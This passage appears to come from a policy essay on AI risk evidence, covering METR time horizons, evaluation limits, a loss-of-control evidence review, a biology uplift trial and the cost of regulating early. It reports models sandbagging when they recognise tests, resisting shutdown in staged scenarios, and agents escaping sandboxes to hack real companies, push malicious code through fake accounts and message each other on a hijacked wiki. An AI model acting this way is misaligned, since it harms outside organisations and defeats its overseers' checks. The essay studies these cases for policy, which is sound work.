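LeCun's argument about accumulating errors makes such a proof look impossible. If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all 17 million were right would be

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^17,000,000 ≈ 1 in 24 million.

The errors didn't accumulate, because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can then try another. This also limits what the proof shows about other work, where nothing rejects mistakes so reliably. No one has yet turned the proof into something people can follow. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

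### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how long a task AI can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. An AI model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

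P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish such a task much faster than that. It will also fail often. If b were 1, the model would reach 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long, or just under seven hours.

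METR now estimates that the best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. If that continued, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

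The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 27 hours might really be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. Long tasks are the hardest to time. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that took eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

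Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't reflect equal improvements in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive than it looked, though the past year's growth was above that easier range.

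### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) give AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as the professionals' work. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). An agent that fails more than half its projects is still too unreliable for most clients, but a sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is confined to tasks that can be graded automatically.

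### Which harms need a cat's abilities?

How fast a system learns is different from how much it can do once it has learned. LeCun himself points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. The gadget doesn't learn from its games. AI developers also have to go through slow training only once, because they can copy a trained model as often as they like, whereas every kitten has to learn from scratch.

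An AI's lack of an ability protects people only if the harm requires that ability and nobody else supplies it. People who misuse AI supply many abilities themselves. A terrorist who asks a model for advice already has hands, eyes, a memory and a lifetime's experience of how objects behave. The table applies this test to five of the harms raised in this dispute.

| Harm | What the AI system needs | What people supply | How far the cat comparison bears on it |
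|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to break into computers | Skill with code over many dependent steps | Motive, money and a choice of target | Hardly at all |
| A novice uses AI advice to make a biological weapon | Expert knowledge, and the ability to work out why a procedure failed | Hands, eyes and materials | Somewhat |
| An AI agent escapes and copies itself to outside servers | Skill with code, and planning over hours or days | Nothing, except weak security | A little |
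| Companies and governments hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back | Work good enough for people to rely on | Authority and physical labour | Somewhat |
| An AI system takes power and keeps it against human resistance | Long plans in unfamiliar situations, and control over power stations, chip factories and machines | Whatever it can buy, or obtain by deception or threats | A great deal |

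Hacking is the clearest counterexample to the premise. It happens entirely in software, so it doesn't require an understanding of how physical objects behave. The attacker finds out quickly whether a step has worked, and a model can practise on copies of the target. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had already broken into outside companies' systems during tests.

Biology is a less clear case, and LeCun's view of physical understanding helps explain why. Much laboratory skill is noticing that a liquid looks wrong or a culture smells odd, and a model with a poor understanding of the physical world will be worse at helping with this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to novices' performance on laboratory tasks. But a user can describe what went wrong or send a photograph, and a model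 trained on thousands of accounts of failed experiments may recognise the problem even if it doesn't understand how liquids move.

The cat comparison is most useful for assessing the risk of a lasting takeover. To stay in power, an AI system would have to keep data centres running for years while people tried to stop it and kept changing their methods. A system whose parameters stay fixed between versions would be at a disadvantage against opponents who learn every day. It would also depend on human labour for nearly all physical work as long as robot arms fail to put objects where they should. The weak results on physics and robotics are therefore good evidence that no present system could take over and stay in power alone. They are weaker evidence against a gradual loss of control, in which people keep doing the physical work because their employers tell them to.

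Current AI might also help to build the better learner, since writing and running experiments is largely software work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2*, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Even though no system has yet matched a cat, governments will have less time to prepare than LeCun expects if such tools help researchers find the missing ideas sooner.

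### Does success in mathematics and code carry over?

LeCun's best reply is that mathematics and programming are exceptions, as he already grants, because a computer can check the answers. In most other fields, as LeCun and Manyika discuss, a person has to judge which answer was good. On this view, the Riemann proof and the 27-hour horizon both come from the same special case, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate from them to fields where success is slow to appear and hard to recognise.

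Several findings support him. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other work may not have sped up in the same way. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

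The widest gap appears in data from inside the AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimated task lengths were 33 times longer than those of the tasks AI completed at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. Some gap is to be expected, because real work involves vague instructions and colleagues who change their minds. At METR's rate, closing a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or a year and a half. That would delay the abilities people worry about but not rule them out, unless the gap keeps growing, as Naam believes it is.

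The Remote Labor Index is evidence against LeCun's view, because people judge its freelance projects and the scores still rose. METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, though they remain weaker on them. Waymo's cars work on open streets, where pedestrians can behave in ways the training data doesn't cover, although the company has spent years preparing for the cities it serves.

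Even if LeCun's reply is entirely correct, it covers only some of the harms. It gives governments reason to doubt that a takeover is near, but criminals could still find AI useful. A computer can check whether a break-in has worked much as it can check a proof, so LeCun's own explanation of AI's success in mathematics implies that AI will also succeed at hacking.

### Results that would count against each side

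LeCun says that language models can't acquire a cat's understanding of the world by growing larger. It would be strong evidence against this if a model of the present kind came close to the 92% that people score on the secret part of IntPhys 2, or if agents met an employer's standard on months of loosely defined work. The policy premise, that systems without this understanding aren't dangerous, is easier to refute. It would be false if someone used a system that still failed the physics tests to shut down a country's hospitals, even though a person gave the instructions.

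His opponents' predictions could also prove wrong. If models complete every simulated attack for several years while losses from real cybercrime rise no faster than before, then either narrow skill was not enough for grave harm or defenders gained as much from it as attackers did. If time horizons reach hundreds of hours while scores on the Remote Labor Index stay near their present level, then success on checkable problems is the special case that LeCun describes. People who fear a takeover in the next few years would have to reconsider if robots and agents kept failing in unfamiliar settings despite much more training.

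Additional famous proofs by AI would do little to resolve the disagreement, since both sides now expect them. A robot that learned as well as a cat would not necessarily be dangerous either. It might find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen after one look but be unable to write a software exploit. It would then meet LeCun's condition for starting the debate while posing less risk than some AI systems already on sale.

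## Can tests show a danger before it does harm?

A rule triggered by tested capabilities protects people only if a test reveals a dangerous ability before someone uses it to hurt them. This has happened at least once. Anthropic knew that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws before deciding who could use the model. But testers can miss an ability a model has, or report a danger that wouldn't exist outside the test, and nobody knows how often either mistake happens.

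### Abilities that tests miss

Testers always measure a model together with the prompts, tools and computing power they give it. If a company tests a model that finds software flaws without giving it the tools security experts normally use, and customers later connect those tools, the company has tested a weaker system than the one its customers use. Testers also make far fewer attempts than attackers can, so they may miss an attack that works only once in a hundred tries.

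A low score is more convincing if the testers worked hard to raise it, for instance with expert prompts and extra training. Even then, someone else might get a higher score.

Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. They may then behave better than they would in real use, or perform below their ability, as some models did in the laboratory when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In March, METR (2026) warned in a review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that this awareness might be weakening Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the same problem among its limitations, along with the possibility that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

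Tests of what a model would choose to do lose the most reliability when the model can recognize that it is being tested. Testers can check an ability by giving the model every reason to use it, but they can't easily use a test to learn how the model behaves when it isn't being observed.

### Dangers that tests exaggerate

Test scores can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model's training text may include the test questions, so the model can score well from memory. Many tests also consist of short questions with clear answers, while a real attack involves long work with missing information and things that break.

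Artificial scenarios can also make a model's behaviour hard to interpret. One study put 16 models in invented crises in which they faced shutdown, and many took harmful actions to avoid it. But the scenarios gave the models no harmless way to preserve their goals. The models may have been solving the problem they were given, or playing the role the story suggested, rather than trying to survive. Some critics compare such research to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, and warn that researchers are again seeing human-like strategy in behaviour that has simpler explanations.

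### Nineteen studies of loss of control

These problems are most serious for loss of control, because the evidence for it comes largely from artificial tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines the quality of the evidence from 19 studies for eight properties that theorists think could help an AI system gain power and resist human control. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all.

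Three of the authors independently scored each assessment on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote:

- **Construct validity** is whether a test measures the property it claims to measure. A model that appears to understand its own situation may only have memorised the test.
- **Content validity** is whether the test covers the whole property. A model that can copy itself to another computer may still be unable to pay for that computer or avoid detection.
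- **External validity** is whether the result would hold in real use.

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" meant the study's evidence was classed as speculative. If most scores were "proceed with caution", the evidence made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether it supported or opposed the property. If most were "reasonable", the evidence made the property highly plausible or highly implausible.

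| Property | What it means | Assessments for and against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without help | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an aim that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
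| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how developers score its work | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and whether it is in a test | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

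None of the 25 assessments received a "reasonable" score for external validity. Only one received a "highly" verdict of any kind, and it was evidence against the danger, because models failed a well-designed test of situational awareness.

Uuk and colleagues sum up the evidence by calling loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is, so someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both accept it. Despite the word "weakly", 20 of the 25 assessments pointed towards a dangerous property. But nobody has a tested model of how the eight properties combine, so we can't conclude that a system with all of them would escape control.

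The scoring rules affect the verdict a good deal. Under them, no number of weakly plausible studies can make a property highly plausible. When Uuk and colleagues tried stricter scoring, it left strategic deception as the only weakly plausible property. More lenient scoring raised both strategic deception and agency to highly plausible.

The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, and the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. Its conclusion about situational awareness is probably the most out of date, since METR was warning about models' awareness of tests only seven months later. The review also does not cover gradual loss of control.

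Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action on extreme AI risks. Their co-authors include researchers at the University of Cambridge, the AI Standards Lab and the research organisation RAND, and one independent researcher. Given the institute's position, readers might expect a more alarming verdict. The team also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and still found only weak support. The results also call for caution because the team used AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic to look for weaknesses in the studies, and the human raters were not strictly kept from seeing the models' output before they scored.

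Uuk and colleagues argue that realistic evidence of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get until something goes wrong. No responsible researcher, for example, would release a model onto the internet to see whether it could survive there against human resistance. They conclude that regulators should not demand the same standard of evidence for loss of control as for simpler risks.

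People who want evidence of actual harm have good reason to be wary of that conclusion, because others could use it to defend any claim about a danger that nobody can safely test. It is easier to accept as a reason to require testing and monitoring, which is mostly what Uuk and colleagues ask for, than as a reason for a ban. They also say regulators shouldn't take resources away from risks with better evidence.

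### What 153 novices could do in a laboratory

In biology, researchers can compare test scores with what people actually achieve. By 2025 the best models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices, so several developers, including Anthropic in May, added safeguards that year.

A month later, 153 people with little laboratory experience began the largest public trial of whether such help works. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. All the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.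 They had to find their own instructions and materials for five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This was the main outcome, and the difference was not significant overall or on any single task.

This is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few people succeeded that the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times it. The study would have needed 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

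The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

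The trial also shows why high scores on written tests had overstated the models' usefulness. Novices could get good step-by-step instructions for routine work, but on a task that required careful design, the models often gave wrong answers and the novices couldn't tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became surer that it would have helped.

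LeCun and those who want evidence of harm can conclude that the developers who added safeguards in 2025 were guarding against a danger that was probably small then. They can also argue from the trial that governments shouldn't base restrictions on written tests alone. But they can't conclude that the models on sale in December 2026 are harmless, because those models are more than a year newer. The trial also tested only novices, so it doesn't show how much AI helps a trained biologist.

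Supporters of precaution can point to the trial's timing, though they can't use its results as proof of danger. Anthropic had to decide whether to add safeguards in May 2025, but Hong and colleagues didn't publish their results until February 2026, and by then developers had released newer models. A government that insisted on a trial of this quality would always be judging the previous generation of models. Waiting would probably have done no harm in this case, but nobody knew that when Anthropic had to decide.

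More recent evidence is less reassuring, though harder to check. In a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that the company keeps strong biological safeguards because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people. He adds that Anthropic has blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Yet the company did not apply these safeguards consistently. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted 11 months. Even when a test result, or doubt about one, triggers a safeguard, someone still has to check that the safeguard is on.

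### Agents that left their tests

In 2026, tests of AI agents caused harm. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). These models were the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January.

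All four happened during exercises in which the model had to find information hidden in a fictional company's computers. Testers told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have it because an outside partner had set up the exercises wrongly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes what followed.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | Anthropic's judgement of its behaviour |
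|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Ignored strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Internal research model | Broke into other organisations' accounts, and stopped when it realised they were real | Misread the evidence but showed some concern about real effects |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copying user data and deleting records | Knew the company was real but didn't check whether it had permission |
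| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet examined in depth |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In nine of 43 test runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

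### Bad sandboxes or bad behaviour?

LeCun blames the people who built the tests. He told Fortune that their sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from everything else, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Moody (2026), writing on Techdirt, similarly objects to calling the agents "rogue", because doing so treats software as a person.

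Considerable evidence supports this reading. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The testers had given the models false information about where they were and had not told them which systems were off limits. The Mythos 5 exercise had no solution within its intended limits. In July, Anthropic gave an explanation close to LeCun's. It described the incidents as mainly operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation.

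By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It had relied too much on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Researchers then showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. They also reran the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model more readily acknowledged possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown "biased reasoning", by reading evidence in ways that justified continuing, and "recklessness", by pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It judged both to be forms of misalignment.

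Both explanations can be true, since a leaky sandbox can give a badly behaved agent its opportunity. If the sandbox alone explained what happened, though, different models should behave much alike in it. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The British test is also hard to explain as a leak, because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. LeCun could still call that poor design, and AISI no longer turns on access as standard practice. But companies sell agents to people who want them to use the internet, so a sandbox can't be the main protection once an agent is in ordinary use.

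Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, so they provide little support for the idea that AI systems already seek power for themselves. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious, although most of those records came from work that gave a model little opportunity to attack anyone. In the British test, which did provide that opportunity, the rate of attacks was 21%. The research model that stopped its attack may have done so by chance, since it usually continued when researchers reran the situation.

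Anthropic has a stake in how people understand these events, and its public statements about them have not always been consistent. Mowshowitz relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were best explained by the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, then later backed away from that claim. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. An independent investigation would be more credible than the company's own account, and Anthropic has given METR wide access to conduct one.

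### What the incidents say about testing

Capability tests had already shown that models of this kind could break into computers, but not that a model would break into strangers' computers during an exercise. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, but a company can test for a specific failure only after someone has thought of it or it has happened.

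The newer models' better results again raise the problem that a model may recognize a test. In Anthropic's recreation, they took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. That might mean they would refuse in the real world, or that, like Mythos 5, they would call the real world a simulation. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why its successors did better. A regulator looking only at the scores couldn't tell whether training had improved the models or they had noticed that they were in a test.

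Harm can also be hard to see. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, which its first search missed. Moody describes another case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about their tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. A government that waits for demonstrated harm depends on companies to look for it and report what they find.

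### When a model is safe because it is weak

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low for the models Anthropic had in July, mainly because those models had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

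The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review or remove passages from it, but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

A simple formula shows why the reason for a low risk matters. Let m be the chance that a model is seriously misaligned, c the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and s the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. Then

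risk = m × c × s.

With invented numbers, if m is 10%, s is 50% and c is 0.1%, the risk is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. If a more capable successor raises c to 20% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1%, 200 times higher. The company's training and safeguards would be no worse than before, but they would have to make up for the protection that the model's weakness used to provide.

To keep the risk at its old level, the company would have to cut m × s by a factor of 200 and show that it had. Researchers can't yet measure either number well. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to pass the tests.

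LeCun could accept METR's conclusion about July's models, since he also thinks that present AI is too limited to threaten humanity. But the argument that a model is safe because it is too weak has to be made again for each new model, and it fails once a model is capable enough. There are signs that models may be approaching that point in AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

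It is also becoming harder to show that a model lacks a capability. Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's review had a mid-July cut-off for models, and METR published its verdict on 20 October. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they nearly doubled between those dates.

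## What it costs to act too early or too late

Good tests take time, and so do laws. How to resolve the evidence dilemma therefore depends partly on whether acting too early or too late does more harm.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar dilemma for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but once those consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In his example, people could easily have changed how they built and used cars in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time people could measure it, whole economies depended on cars.

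Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. By that standard, a company should offer a powerful new model to a few customers before publishing its weights, because it can widen access later but can't recall published weights. The advice also applies to laws. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, an official could raise the compute threshold if it covered too many models but couldn't lower it if it covered too few.

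In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objects that flexibility costs money. Someone in 1908 who couldn't foresee smog had no reason to pay for monitoring the air. Collingridge thought people deciding about a new technology know too little to calculate expected gains, but Croy replies that without some prediction, nobody can say how much flexibility is worth buying. He also thinks that with most technologies, people are somewhere between knowing nothing and finding out too late. AI is probably one of these technologies, since researchers can already test for some of its dangers.

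### When an early rule is worth its cost

The break-even formula used earlier to discuss extinction estimates compared having a rule with having none. A government deciding when to act has to compare a rule now with a similar rule later. In the same formula, p is now the chance of a disaster before the later law could take effect, and C the cost of having the rule in the meantime. L is still the harm from the disaster, and r the share of it the rule would prevent. Acting early is worthwhile if

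p × L × r > C.

The table applies this to two rules, either of which a government could adopt now or in three years. All the numbers are invented.

| | Reporting duty | Ban on training frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over three years (C) | $30 million | $300 billion |
| Harm from the disaster (L) | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Share of the harm prevented (r) | 1% | 80% |
| Break-even probability, C ÷ (L × r) | 0.3% | 37.5% |

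Three legislators who put the chance of disaster at 1%, 10% and 30% could all vote for the reporting duty and against the ban. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that risk estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because the legislators need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below each measure's break-even point.

The method fails when legislators can't agree on whether the chance of disaster is above the break-even probability. A fourth legislator who put the chance at 50% would want the ban, and the formula can't show who is right. The answer also depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If the harm were $100 trillion, the ban's break-even probability would fall to just under 0.4%. Nobody has an agreed figure for extinction, and if the loss is unlimited, any chance of it would justify any cost.

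The share of harm prevented is just as uncertain. If the reporting duty prevented one disaster in 10,000 instead of one in 100, its break-even probability would rise from 0.3% to 30%. A ban could even increase the danger if it moved training to a country with weaker safeguards.

### What waiting can teach

Waiting is useful if a government learns something in the meantime. Suppose it thinks frontier training is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 60% chance of the disaster within three years, or nearly safe, with a 2% chance. The average chance is 31%, so the ban in the table isn't worth imposing.

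If the government could find out which was true, it would impose the ban only in the dangerous case. The ban would then prevent $480 billion in expected harm at a cost of $300 billion, a gain of $180 billion. Since there is a 50% chance of that case, finding out is worth up to $90 billion. But some harm may occur while the government waits. If a tenth of the preventable harm occurred before it had an answer, and the ban still cost $300 billion, the value of waiting would fall to $66 billion.

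If nobody has to run tests or report the results, the government may still be at 31% when the wait is over, having exposed people to the danger without learning anything. This is the strongest reason for adopting process rules early. In this example, a $30 million reporting duty that prevented no disasters directly would still be worth having if it had just a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the question. Casper and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments tend to invest too little in gathering evidence when they design institutions.

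Learning more about a risk is also useless if it comes too late to act on. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is and may achieve little once it has spread. The comparison fits published model weights, or an agent that copies itself between computers. It fits a biased loan-screening program much less well, because a bank can stop using the program when someone finds the bias. Epidemiologists also know from past outbreaks how infections spread, whereas nobody has comparable experience of AI systems escaping control.

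A government could also pass a law now and delay its effect. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes laws that take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Its sample bill would fine people who exported the weights of certain models without permission. The bill would take effect a month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated test could identify those models for $10,000 or less each, with error rates of at most 1%.

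O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, acknowledge that AI might develop a dangerous ability before there is a test for it. The bill in their example covers models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. Even Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial couldn't settle how much AI helped novices, so an automated test with a 1% error rate could take a long time to develop.

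### How long laws take

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology the "pacing problem". For example, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the 2021 proposal had no specific rules for such models. The European Parliament's June 2023 version did, and enforcement began about 38 months later. In California, SB 53 took effect 23 months after its predecessor, SB 1047, was introduced, despite the veto of that earlier bill.

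The table shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would grow over each period if it doubled every seven months or every 3.6 months. The slower rate is the trend since 2019 that Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026, and the faster rate is METR's recent estimate.

| Period | Months | Growth at the slower rate | Growth at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's proposal to enforcement on general-purpose models | 63 | 512-fold | 185,000-fold |
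| Parliament's version to the same date | 38 | 43-fold | 1,500-fold |
| SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 taking effect | 23 | 10-fold | 84-fold |

These figures are a poor basis for a forecast. If the best models' 27-hour horizon kept growing at the faster rate for another 63 months, AI would complete tasks that take one person about 2,500 years of full-time work. Nobody could test that, and many things could slow the trend before then. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to task length. But even at the slower rate, AI could come to handle tasks ten times as long in the time California's legislature took to turn a first bill into a working law.

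Some of the delay was useful. If the EU had quickly adopted the Commission's first draft, the law would have had no specific rules for the models behind ChatGPT. Other delays achieved nothing. President Biden ordered reporting requirements for advanced models in October 2023, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) did not propose the details until 11 months later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule.

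Governments can move faster when they have an existing law to copy. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment aligning New York's RAISE Act with SB 53 became law in March 2026, two months after its introduction.

### What early rules cost companies

Documentation and testing seem to cost little compared with building a frontier model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the Parliament's version of the AI Act, which the group considered the strictest then under negotiation. Extra testing, outside evaluation and paperwork would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the total investment, for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and about €820,000, or 1.34%, for one trained with 10²⁴.

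The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, describes its calculations as back-of-the-envelope. Its percentages are low partly because it counts the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for other models. According to O'Keefe and Frazier, training with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. Compliance would cost about 1.5% of that, which is still modest. But the estimate leaves out the cost of delay. The Future Society assumes more than five months of extra internal evaluation for the largest models. If a company couldn't release its model until the evaluation was finished, it could lose far more in sales than it spent on salaries.

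Estimates for the proposed American reporting rule also vary widely. According to Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, the government expected the rule to take at most 15 companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Industry groups called the total far too low, and the head of a payments company put the cost at up to $815,500 a year for each company. Even at that cost, 15 companies would spend about $37 million over three years, not far above the invented $30 million in the earlier example.

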